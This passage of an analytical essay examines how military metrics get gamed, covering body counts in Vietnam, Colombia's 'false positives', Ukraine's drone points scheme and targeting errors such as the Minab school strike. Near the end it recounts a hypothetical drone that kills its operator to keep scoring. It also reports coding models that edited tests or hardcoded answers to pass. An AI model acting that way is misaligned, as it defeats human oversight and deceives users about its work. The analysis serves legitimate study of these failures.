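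| What people do | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 160 | 100 | 260 | 62% |
| Half the flagged fighters hide the sign | 80 | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| Informers plant it on 100 others | 160 | 200 | 360 | 44% |
| Both | 80 | 200 | 280 | 29% |

Hiding and planting each halve the odds that a flagged man is a fighter, so together they cut the odds to a quarter. Headquarters would have noticed if hiding alone had shortened the list from 260 names to 180, or if planting alone had lengthened it to 360. Together they lengthen it only to 280, too small a change to alert headquarters.

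Handing over a phone can produce both changes at once. If 80 of the flagged fighters give their phones to relatives who were not on the list, the force's list still contains the same 260 phones, with the same numbers and histories, but the share carried by fighters falls from 62 to 31 percent.

If the force notices that it is finding fewer fighters and lowers the threshold to compensate, it will make matters worse by adding still more men who merely resemble fighters. It may also start to rely more on informers because the technical sign has become less productive, which gives people with grudges more opportunity to denounce their enemies.

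A force has to keep checking who the flagged people are to find out whether any of this is happening. Even a good check before the campaign is not enough, because the people under observation had no reason to respond to the sign until the force began acting on it.

### Keeping the criteria secret

The obvious defence is to keep the criteria secret. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers secrecy alongside several other ways to stop people gaming a measure. He is writing about schools, companies and public agencies, but an army faces many of the same choices.

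He argues that a secret measure is hard to game, but that people tend to work it out by seeing who gets rewarded, especially when it is used repeatedly or they can see data being collected. In war, a missile strike takes the place of the reward, and people nearby can see who is hit. If a group loses several men soon after they switch on their phones, it can infer from the strikes alone that the phones are being used to target them.

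Armed groups also have more reason than farmers to study the strikes, and they can more easily share what they learn. Fighters may therefore be the first to stop showing a sign that a secret criterion relies on, while civilians go on showing it because nobody has told them it is dangerous. When that happens, secrecy still prevents civilians from protecting themselves, even though it no longer keeps the criterion accurate.

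Keeping the criteria secret also does little to prevent denunciation. An informer who wants a rival dead provides the incriminating information himself, and he can try another story if the first one fails.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a criterion, as Heller complained about signature strikes. These outsiders include local people who could explain what else a sign might mean. Manheim notes that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness, and that systems run by public authorities must meet a higher standard of fairness than private ones.

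Some secrecy is still justified, because a force that published the exact calls and journeys that together trigger an investigation would be showing its enemies how to exploit them. But once the enemy has plainly worked out a sign, hiding it from the public protects little except the force's reputation. The force could also publish how often its criteria turn out to be wrong without publishing the criteria, and let inspectors with security clearance test them.

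### Chance, extra signs and later judgement

Randomness makes exploitation less rewarding, because nobody can be sure which behaviour will count. During the campaign in Laos, the Air Force scheduled its daytime flights to return before the ground crews changed shifts. This left a regular gap before the night patrols arrived, and the North Vietnamese ran convoys through it. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre for part of the campaign, complained that aircraft bombed the same choke points at about the same time every year. The North Vietnamese therefore knew where to put their repair crews and anti-aircraft guns. Varying the schedule would have made ground operations somewhat less efficient, but it would also have made it harder for the drivers to plan around the flights.

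A force could not defend choosing whom to kill at random, so any randomness should be in how it checks tips. Suppose it randomly picks one tip in five to investigate from scratch, doesn't tell the informer which, and always detects a lie in the tips it investigates. An informer who gives one false tip has a 20 percent chance of being caught, which rises to 89 percent if he gives ten. These investigations would have to be in addition to the verification the law requires for every target, or the other four tips in five would go unexamined.

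Manheim argues that using several measures can also help, because each tends to demand different behaviour and gaming them all is harder. For targeting, the effect depends on how the force combines them. If it requires every sign, an informer has to plant them all, but a fighter can escape by hiding any one. Accepting any single sign makes it harder for fighters to escape but easier for informers to frame someone. A force that takes the presumption of civilian protection seriously should require every sign, accept that more fighters will get away, and avoid taking all the signs from the same phone.

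Manheim's last option is to settle part of the measure after people have acted, when it is too late for them to adapt. He warns that this looks unfair and can become corrupt, and suggests that someone not directly involved should decide. This approach could work for paying informers. A separate office could check last year's tips against what investigators have since learned, and pay for the ones that proved true.

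A force cannot choose its targeting criterion after an attack, because it has to know what makes a man a lawful target before it attacks him. If it chose afterwards, it could always find a criterion to fit some feature of the dead man's life.

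## Forces rewarded by the number they kill

When commanders reward their troops for the number of enemies they kill, the troops can exploit the measure by inventing kills, relabeling dead civilians as enemies, or killing people to raise the count. All three are examples of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect.

Some forces have made the reward much more explicit than others. American commanders in Vietnam mostly gave promotions and leave at their own discretion. The Colombian army put part of its reward scheme in a secret directive, and Ukraine has announced how many points a dead soldier or a damaged tank earns.

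### The body count in Vietnam

The American military was not allowed to launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, so it hoped to win by killing enemy fighters in the South faster than the enemy could replace them. Planners called that threshold the crossover point. They had no advancing front line to measure, so they judged progress largely by counting bodies.

Donald Campbell used the body count as an example when he set out Campbell's law in the 1970s. The law is that using a number to make decisions corrupts both the number and whatever it is supposed to monitor. According to Campbell, the body count began as a reform. Earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been unbelievably large and impossible to verify, so the military began to count only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to evaluate battalions, which gave troops a new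 goal, "that of having bodies to count".

Campbell blamed the goal of high body counts for the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American troops killed more than 500 civilians. That explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete, because most of the victims were never counted. The journalist Nick Turse reports in a book excerpt published by Guernica that the division responsible claimed only 128 enemy dead. Campbell also conceded that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal.

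There is better evidence that the count mattered to officers' careers. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, describes heavy pressure from the American command in Saigon and says that reporting low counts harmed an officer's chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that superiors would radio him after a battle in Vietnam and tell him to make up a number if he didn't have one. Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

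Ordinary soldiers had their own reasons to report kills, which according to Guernica included medals, extra beer and a few days at a beach resort. Officers might also keep a unit in the field longer if its kill count fell short, which exposed the men to more danger.

Soldiers did worse than make up numbers. In September 1969 an American unit fired on a group of Vietnamese and found dead and wounded children when it reached them. One official document listed the dead as Viet Cong and another as North Vietnamese soldiers. A year earlier, a lieutenant had radioed that his men were holding a wounded, unarmed prisoner. According to the lieutenant's later testimony, his captain replied that he wanted a body count, not prisoners. The lieutenant told his men not to kill the prisoner, but his radio operator shot the man anyway.

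People can also game a measure without lying or breaking a rule. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and neglected waters where they were more likely to find insurgents. Their choice is an example of the non-causal cobra effect.

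In the 1970s Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. About six in ten said the body count was often inflated. Only 19 percent said that, before My Lai became public, the chain of command had carefully followed the rules of engagement. *The War in Numbers* quotes one general calling the count "A fake – totally worthless." The generals may have wanted to distance themselves from an unpopular measure after a lost war, but they were also admitting that forces they had led filed false reports.

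### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Ninth Infantry Division carried out an offensive called Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated farming region. *A My Lai a Month* (Turse 2008) reports that the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead, lost 267 Americans and captured 748 weapons. That is about 15 claimed dead for every weapon captured, although the guerrillas were known to be well armed.

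The missing weapons do not prove that the dead were civilians, because guerrillas could carry off a dead man's rifle and helicopters killed people whose bodies no soldier reached. But if all 10,899 of the dead were armed, the division recovered only about one weapon in 15. If it recovered half of the weapons, about 1,500 of the dead were armed.

A soldier who had served in the division wrote letters to senior generals, signed "Concerned Sergeant," saying that units that could not produce weapons claimed the weapons had been destroyed by bullets or had fallen into a canal. He wrote that units kept using the canal excuse in the dry season, when many of the canals had no water.

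Comparisons with other units also count against the innocent explanations. David Hackworth, who commanded a battalion in the division, wrote that the division had the lowest ratio of captured weapons to claimed kills in Vietnam. Major Edwin Deagle analysed the division's figures and found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 percent of the weapons, six times the average for the other nine. If weapons were missing because they had been lost in the delta's canals, this should have affected every battalion.

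The pressure for kills seems to have loosened the criteria for choosing targets. The sergeant wrote that helicopter crews hovered over farmers until they panicked, then shot them for running. Major William Taylor recalled flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, a senior officer of the division, when their door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. Hunt told him that their black pyjamas showed they were Viet Cong, and Taylor replied that he thought farm workers wore them too.

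Louis Janowski, an American adviser in the delta, wrote in a 1970 report that he believed the Viet Cong share of those killed in similar helicopter missions was roughly the same as their share of the population. By his estimate, where 8 percent of people were Viet Cong, about 8 percent of the dead were too. If he was right, the crews would have done no worse by choosing people at random. He based his estimate on his impressions from flying on the missions and evacuating the wounded, not on a count.

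Hunt denied that the emphasis on body count had led to mass killing, and said the division did its best to protect civilians. But several of its officers and soldiers contradicted him, and an internal Army review in 1970 found the sergeant's claims plausible. The review described the pressure to either kill indiscriminately or report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy as "practically irresistible". Senior officials discussed the allegations but did not order an investigation.

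### Were the totals too high?

*The War in Numbers* accepts that units wildly exaggerated their counts but argues that the reported total of communist losses may not have been too high. American forces relied heavily on bombs and artillery and could seldom inspect the places they hit. Guerrillas also carried away their dead, and many of them died of disease. The chapter estimates that Americans could have counted fewer than half of the communist military dead, so the uncounted deaths may have balanced the invented ones.

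This is plausible, although nobody has an independent count of either group. Even if it is true, it does little to justify using the body count to measure performance. Suppose one battalion kills 100 fighters but can count only 40 of them, while another kills 40 and claims 100. The total of 140 is right, but headquarters will promote the wrong commander. The total can also match enemy losses even if some of the people counted were not enemies.

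To find the crossover point, the Americans also needed to know the enemy's strength, and commanders wanted that number to be low. In the autumn of 1967 the command in Saigon stopped counting village militias and political workers, and its total fell from 295,840 to 235,852 in a month. The command was manipulating its own metric, because the people it left out were still part of the war.

Commanders also pressed for low estimates of the enemy troops still included in the total. The command estimated that 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars were in South Vietnam at the end of January 1968, when the communists launched the Tet Offensive, an attack across the country. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501. The low estimate may have helped the communists achieve surprise.

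### Colombia's false positives

Colombian soldiers killed thousands of civilians and presented them as guerrillas who had died in combat, a practice that became known as "false positives". It existed before Álvaro Uribe took office as president in 2002 but became far more common after he expanded the army and intensified the war against two guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN.

*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes Army Directive 29, a secret order of November 2005 that set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal groups. In principle the money was for civilian informers, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit on rewards for ordinary guerrillas. Soldiers did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could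 justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

Other rewards were informal and began earlier. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays. Officers could earn medals, training courses and promotion. A colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said his commander wanted their brigade to top the ranking for rebels killed, and that those who missed their quota had to leave or move elsewhere.

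Soldiers lured poor young men with false offers of work, killed them and placed weapons on their bodies. Some units used recruiters. El Espectador's *JEP confirma responsabilidad en crímenes del subcaso Norte de Santander* (2026) reports a court's finding that these recruiters were paid to find defenceless civilians and hand them over. The staging was sometimes careless. Investigators found one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another, supposedly killed in combat, with a gun magazine inside his boot.

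A 2016 peace agreement with the FARC created the court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, in its Spanish initials). The court has repeatedly raised its count of victims. MercoPress' *Investigation into Colombian forces extrajudicial killings of 6,402 civilians* (2021) reports that prosecutors had documented 2,248 cases and that the court found another 4,154, all between 2002 and 2008. In April 2026 the court announced 7,837 victims, and according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*, it has since raised the number to 7,961, all identified by name.

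The newer totals cover 1990 to 2016, so they should not be attributed entirely to Uribe's presidency. Infobae's *Álvaro Uribe Vélez acusó a Gustavo Petro y a Iván Cepeda* (2026) quotes his complaint that they blame him for 18 years when he did not govern. But the court has separately established 2,702 killings between 2002 and 2008, according to Noticias Caracol's *Aumenta el número de víctimas de falsos positivos en Colombia*. About three-quarters of these took place from 2005 onwards, while he was in office.

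The total of 7,961 excludes unidentified victims. According to Infobae's *Casos de “falsos positivos” podrían ser más de 21.000* (2026), the court has 21,000 records of such victims, but an official told the magazine Cambio that some may be duplicates. Adding these records to the named victims therefore wouldn't give a true total. A stricter count, limited to victims whose cases judges have examined in detail, stood at 2,374 in 2025, according to Infobae's *JEP ha identificado plenamente a 1.956 víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

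The court has also measured how often reported combat deaths were false. A statement from JEP (2025) describes a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 military units on the Caribbean coast reported as combat deaths between 2002 and 2008. Judges found that 604 of them, almost 76 percent, were unlawful. Some of the victims may have been fighters whom soldiers killed after capture, since the court counts such killings too. The figure covers only these units and can't be applied to the whole country.

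### Colonels, generals and weak courts

Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether rewards helped to cause the killings. They model an officer who divides his effort between fighting guerrillas and killing civilians. In simplified form, his superiors see

recorded kills = guerrillas killed + α × civilians killed

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily he can pass off a civilian as a guerrilla. It is higher where local courts are weak. If the reward for each recorded kill rises, the officer has reason to kill more guerrillas and more civilians.

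The model also helps to distinguish murder from accident. If civilians died only as a by-product of hard fighting, weak courts should be associated with more deaths among both guerrillas and civilians, because officers could count the accidents as successes. If soldiers killed civilians deliberately, weak courts should raise civilian deaths but not necessarily guerrilla deaths.

The researchers tracked killings in 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials before 2000 that concerned judicial staff. They worked out which brigades colonels commanded, partly from old copies of the army's website. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high kill count than a general did.

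| Average per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and presented as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Civilians as a share of both | 1.7% | 19% | 4% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Its middle figure is probably too low, because CINEP, which counts cautiously, lists only 1,513 false-positive victims for 1988 to 2011.

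False positives rose more where colonels commanded a larger share of brigades and where courts were weaker. Weaker courts were not associated with more rebel deaths, which suggests that the false positives were deliberate killings. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if generals had commanded every brigade, there would have been 6 to 7 percent fewer false positives and about 2 percent fewer rebels killed. They also estimate that if every municipality's courts had been as good as the best, there would have been 9 to 10 percent fewer false positives and no fewer rebels killed.

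These effects are small beside the ninefold rise in civilian deaths. The paper suggests that the incentives themselves may have mattered much more, but comparing municipalities could not measure this because the incentives applied across the country at once. The paper also cautions that its estimates are not strictly causal. The result for colonels is less reliable than the other, because very few colonels commanded brigades in 2003 and 2004, and the estimate shrinks by 30 to 50 percent when each municipality is allowed its own trend.

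The army gained little in return, as attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not noticeably decline in areas with more colonels. Complaints against judicial staff became relatively more common in those areas. In the model, an officer who benefits from false positives also benefits from weakening the courts that might expose them, which could explain the complaints.

The court's president, Danilo Rojas Betancourth, has pointed out that the number of false-positive victims grew as guerrilla activity declined. In 2007, he said, there were more than eight for each victim of the FARC's acts of war. A demand for kills could produce this pattern, because civilians remain easy to find when guerrillas retreat and become harder to reach.

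### When Colombia changed the incentives

In 2008 the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, a town next to Bogotá. The government changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. In CINEP's records, average yearly civilian deaths from false positives then fell 96 percent from their 2003–2008 level.

Rebel deaths also fell, by 79 percent, so part of the decline may reflect less fighting. These figures also don't separate the effect of ending the rewards from the effects of the dismissals and the publicity. A change in who commanded does not explain the decline, because colonels led a larger share of brigades after 2008 than before. Yet false positives were no longer more common where colonels commanded, which makes it less likely that colonels were simply worse at controlling their troops.

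When General Jorge Arturo Salgado took over the brigade that had wanted to top the ranking, he investigated its unusually large number of reported kills and dismissed the colonel who later confessed. The brigade's reported kills then fell from 181 to 60 a year.

### Ukraine's price list

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme is closer than either of these to the reward function of a learning system. Units earn points for specified results and spend them on equipment. Accounts differ on when the scheme began, but *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2025) reports a July 2025 announcement that units could exchange points directly for equipment.

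Euromaidan Press' *Politico*, relaying a Politico report, gives the early values as 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank, 40 for destroying one and up to 50 for a mobile rocket system. By autumn 2025 the government had raised the reward for killing a soldier to 12 points, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. Mills's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine* still gives 20 for a damaged tank and up to 50 for a rocket system. The reward for damaging a tank has therefore fallen from the equivalent of killing 3.3 soldiers to 1.7.

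The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that the full list of point values is classified and no longer public, although enemy drone pilots are now worth twice as much as infantrymen. Units also earn points for things other than killing. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) says that capturing a soldier earns more than killing him, and that evacuating wounded comrades with a ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position.

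The government keeps widening the scheme. *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes extensions to reconnaissance, snipers, air defence and army aviation, and a points multiplier for innovation. The ministry also plans to adjust points by the range of a strike, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, an online government store that sells attack drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that more than 400 units ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year. Russia offers cash instead, such as $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank, according to *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025), a copy of a New York Times report.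 Ukrainian drone crews can't take their rewards home, which removes one motive for fraud, but they may still have another because a better drone may help keep them alive.

To claim points, a unit uploads video of the strike to DELTA, the military's system for tracking the battlefield. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two videos. In one case, the attack drone filmed a soldier until impact, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body. The website of the President of Ukraine reports nearly 820,000 recorded drone strikes in one year, so reviewers have a lot of footage to check.

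### Are the points well aimed?

Officials say they revise the values as the battlefield changes. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. By his account, the higher reward for killing soldiers corrected an outdated value. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that the scheme can support compliance with the law of armed conflict and make units more effective. The scheme also sends equipment quickly to crews that have shown they can use it.

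There is some evidence that the points change behaviour. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* quotes soldiers who said that infantry units without full drone teams had created them to earn points. This could be what the government wants, or it could draw men away from holding trenches, which is harder to film.

Al-Majdalani warns that units might chase valuable targets of little military importance, or waste drones on targets that another team has already destroyed. He presents these as risks that follow from Goodhart's law and documents no cases. There seems to be no public evidence of fabrication on a scale close to that in Vietnam or Colombia, but outsiders can't inspect the rejected claims, so they don't know how often units try to fabricate them.

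The scheme's effect on Russian losses is also uncertain. In *War Games*, Shuster relays a report that it doubled kills by drone units. But the number of participating units rose from 95 to 400 between August and September 2025, according to The Guardian, so a higher total could partly reflect more units submitting claims. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when troops have less cover.

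Even if every claim is true, killing soldiers is a proxy for winning the war. President Volodymyr Zelensky described the same crossover point in January 2026, when he said that the optimal level of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, enough to exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. Ukrainian officials counted more than 35,200 Russian soldiers killed or put out of action in April, and said that for five months Russia had been losing more troops than it could mobilise. The analyst Franz-Stefan Gady thought the estimate was reasonable but said Russia would not run out of manpower. Another analyst, Michael Kofman, said that killing infantry alone would not win the war.

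### Competition in the Netzarim corridor

Units may compete over kills even if nobody offers a prize. In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts from soldiers and officers who had served in the Netzarim corridor, an Israeli-controlled strip of land across the middle of Gaza. They said troops shot anyone who crossed an unmarked line and counted the dead as terrorists. One officer said the army's public announcements of enemy dead had turned killing into a contest, so that if one division killed 150 people, the next would aim for 200.

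Another officer said the army had announced about 200 people as dead militants, but intelligence could confirm only ten of them as known Hamas members. The other 190 may have included fighters the army could not name, so these figures do not show how many were civilians. But if he is right, the army had evidence that its announcement was far from certain and did not correct it.

The Israeli military replied that its forces in the corridor followed structured combat procedures and orders approved at the highest level, and that strikes there went through mandatory procedures. It did not say in that reply whether units had competed. The accounts are anonymous and do not establish how common the competition was, or that anyone killed a person mainly to raise the count. But they suggest that public praise can act as a reward even without a directive or a list of prices.

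### Verifying kills

| | What the force rewarded | Who checked the claims | Reported gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Enemy dead, with promotion, leave and medals | Mostly the units that made the claims | Invented kills, relabelled civilians, and killing to fill the count |
| Colombia | Guerrillas killed, with money, leave and promotion | Local prosecutors and courts, often weak | Killing civilians and staging combat |
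| Ukraine | Strikes, captures and support tasks, with points for equipment | Government reviewers using video | Units creating drone teams to earn points, which may be useful |
| Netzarim corridor | No formal reward, but public totals and prestige | Intelligence staff, after the event | Counting anyone who crossed a line as a terrorist |

Requiring more evidence of each kill helps only if the unit can't fabricate it. The small number of captured weapons exposed the claims from Speedy Express. But Colombian soldiers could easily have met a requirement to produce a weapon for every body, because they kept unregistered weapons to plant on their victims.

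Two videos from different drones are much harder to fake. They can show that a strike hit a person, but not always that he was a lawful target. That limit matters less in Ukraine, where drone crews mostly attack uniformed soldiers near a front line. In the Mekong Delta, even a perfect video would have shown only a man in black pyjamas running across a field, and Hunt would have counted him as Viet Cong.

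In Ukraine, a man in uniform may still be trying to surrender. The Washington Post describes footage of a soldier who threw his hands above his head and began to run before the drone reached him. It is unclear whether he meant to give himself up, but reviewers could look for signs like these. If they refused points for unlawful strikes and referred them to investigators, the videos used to count kills would also help protect people.

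Checking must also lead to punishment often enough to outweigh the reward. The United Nations investigator in Colombia cited an estimate that as many as 98.5 percent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. For a soldier who weighed only his own gains and losses, a 1.5 percent chance of punishment would deter a killing only if the punishment was at least 66 times as bad for him as the reward was good. With a 20 percent chance, the punishment would need to be only four times as bad.

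A force could get closer to this by sending outside investigators to a random sample of claimed kills while witnesses can still be found. The investigators would need to establish who the dead were, as the Colombian court did in its 796 cases, but within weeks instead of many years later.

The force can also reward results that are easier to verify, such as captures. One Colombian officer, later a general, reportedly did the opposite and told a subordinate to talk to him about killings, not captures. Ukraine gives more points for a capture than for a kill. Soldiers can still seize innocent people to fill a quota, but a prisoner can tell investigators who he is.

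## Specification gaming and literal execution

A Colombian soldier who staged a battle to earn leave was looking for a way to raise his score. A machine trained to maximise a number can do something similar if it can raise that number in a way its developers didn't foresee. This is called specification gaming. Other systems apply a rule literally to whatever input they receive, without searching for a way to score higher. People die when the rule is too broad or the input is out of date.

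### Head-on attacks in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another using only guns. Heron Systems, a small company, won with a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to nil, often by flying straight at him and firing. US Air Force rules forbid head-on gun attacks in training because the aircraft might collide, so the pilot had probably had little practice at making or avoiding them.

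*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021), by the Lockheed Martin engineers whose agent came second, describes the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. Two jets flying straight at each other at 400 knots each cover that distance in less than two seconds. A pilot would struggle to aim in that time, but the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position.

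Whether this was gaming depends on what DARPA wanted. Heron supplied an agent that could win a simulated gunfight, which may be all DARPA wanted. But tactics for a real aircraft would also have to account for imperfect sensors and the value of getting the aircraft home, which the score left out. The training ban is weak evidence of gaming, because it exists to keep pilots alive in practice and is a poor guide to what they should do in combat. The case seems to lie near the middle of the range between gaming and ingenuity that Krakovna and colleagues described.

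DARPA's next program required its agents to follow flight-safety rules. In 2023 the agents flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack. In Hamilton's telling, the drone killed the operator, and when its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

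News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence about any actual system, but it can still help a designer because the failure it describes depends on certain conditions. The simulation would need an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, and a score that penalized hitting them too little. The drone would also need permission to fire unless someone told it not to. Requiring the operator's approval for each attack would remove the incentive to kill the operator, because the drone could not score afterward. The drone could still gain by misleading the operator into approving an attack.

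Language models that write software provide better evidence of gaming. Developers often reward these models for code that passes automatic tests, and some models have learned to edit the tests, copy stored answers or write code that handles only the cases tested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that several leading models did this, sometimes even when they could correctly say that the user wouldn't want it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it was still an active research problem in 2026.

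There seems to be no public case of a fielded weapon that gamed its objective. If a weapon stops learning before it enters service, it can't learn to exploit new loopholes in combat, but it can still exploit any it learned to use in training.

### A British jet that fitted the rule for a missile

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

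The Patriot's computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, if its flight met certain criteria. The designers had based these criteria on the many such missiles in use around the world, so the criteria were broad enough to include a fast jet descending towards an airfield. The crew's display showed a missile heading straight for them. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed.

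The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct radio link to their battalion headquarters. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The computer applied its criteria as written, and the crew had trained to respond to generic threats rather than to recognise false alarms. No part of this sequence involved a search for loopholes. The error was mainly regressional, because the rule would have misclassified some jets as missiles wherever anyone used it.

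The low base rate of real attacks made such confusion much more dangerous. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the campaign and nine ballistic missile attacks. Iraq's air force did not fly, so Iraq had almost no way to launch an anti-radiation missile. Even with a very low false-alarm rate, almost every warning of one would therefore be wrong. The board of inquiry considered the criteria too broad for the actual threat from Iraq, and narrower ones might have saved the crew.

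### How the school in Minab became a target

American forces that struck the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 also acted on a wrong classification, but one that had been roughly right when first recorded. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the Revolutionary Guard base as parts of one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

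In 2019, an analyst studying possible future targets in Iran wrote a note about a building, but the note never reached the main target database or any commander. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that people reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without updating the database. The note was therefore one of several missed chances to correct the record.

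The database had well-known weaknesses. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry, with an automated replacement years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies.

Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg reporting. Analysts did not have time to update every record. Planners entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists, including working out how each target served the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Maven cut much of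 that work to several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times.

People still reviewed the target after that. Reviewers usually include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and confidence in the label reportedly stayed high throughout. Commanders can also order vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

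Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the teams that specialised in preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No member reviewed the school, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never compulsory. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, since the team might have started from the same record.

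### Counting the dead

Published death tolls for the school strike range from about 150 to nearly 200. Within days of the strike, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* relayed a figure from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gave a higher range from Iranian officials. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) includes the local prosecutor's count, and WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) includes a count from the investigative outlet Drop Site News. Airwars (2026) compiled a list of victims' names from dozens of sources.

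| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, early March | 150 students | 150 |
| Iranian officials, March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12, with teachers and parents |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
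| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The best-supported death toll is about 157, because Airwars identified individual victims and linked children to parents who died with them. Airwars also recorded at least 95 wounded. The prosecutor's breakdown lists 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155, one fewer than his total. In March a journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any of the figures. That caution was reasonable then, but several organisations have since produced totals close to the prosecutor's.

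### People, Maven and Claude

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published less than three weeks after the strike, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had built over decades. Central Command would normally have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. In this view, AI might have prevented the disaster, because a program could have compared satellite images or found the school online. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

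In September, officials who had worked on the Pentagon's inquiry agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but they also blamed an over-reliance on Maven, whose users partly expected it to flag stale information. Albergotti's sources, by contrast, mostly described how American targeting usually works. Both groups are anonymous, and the September officials said they could share only part of what they knew.

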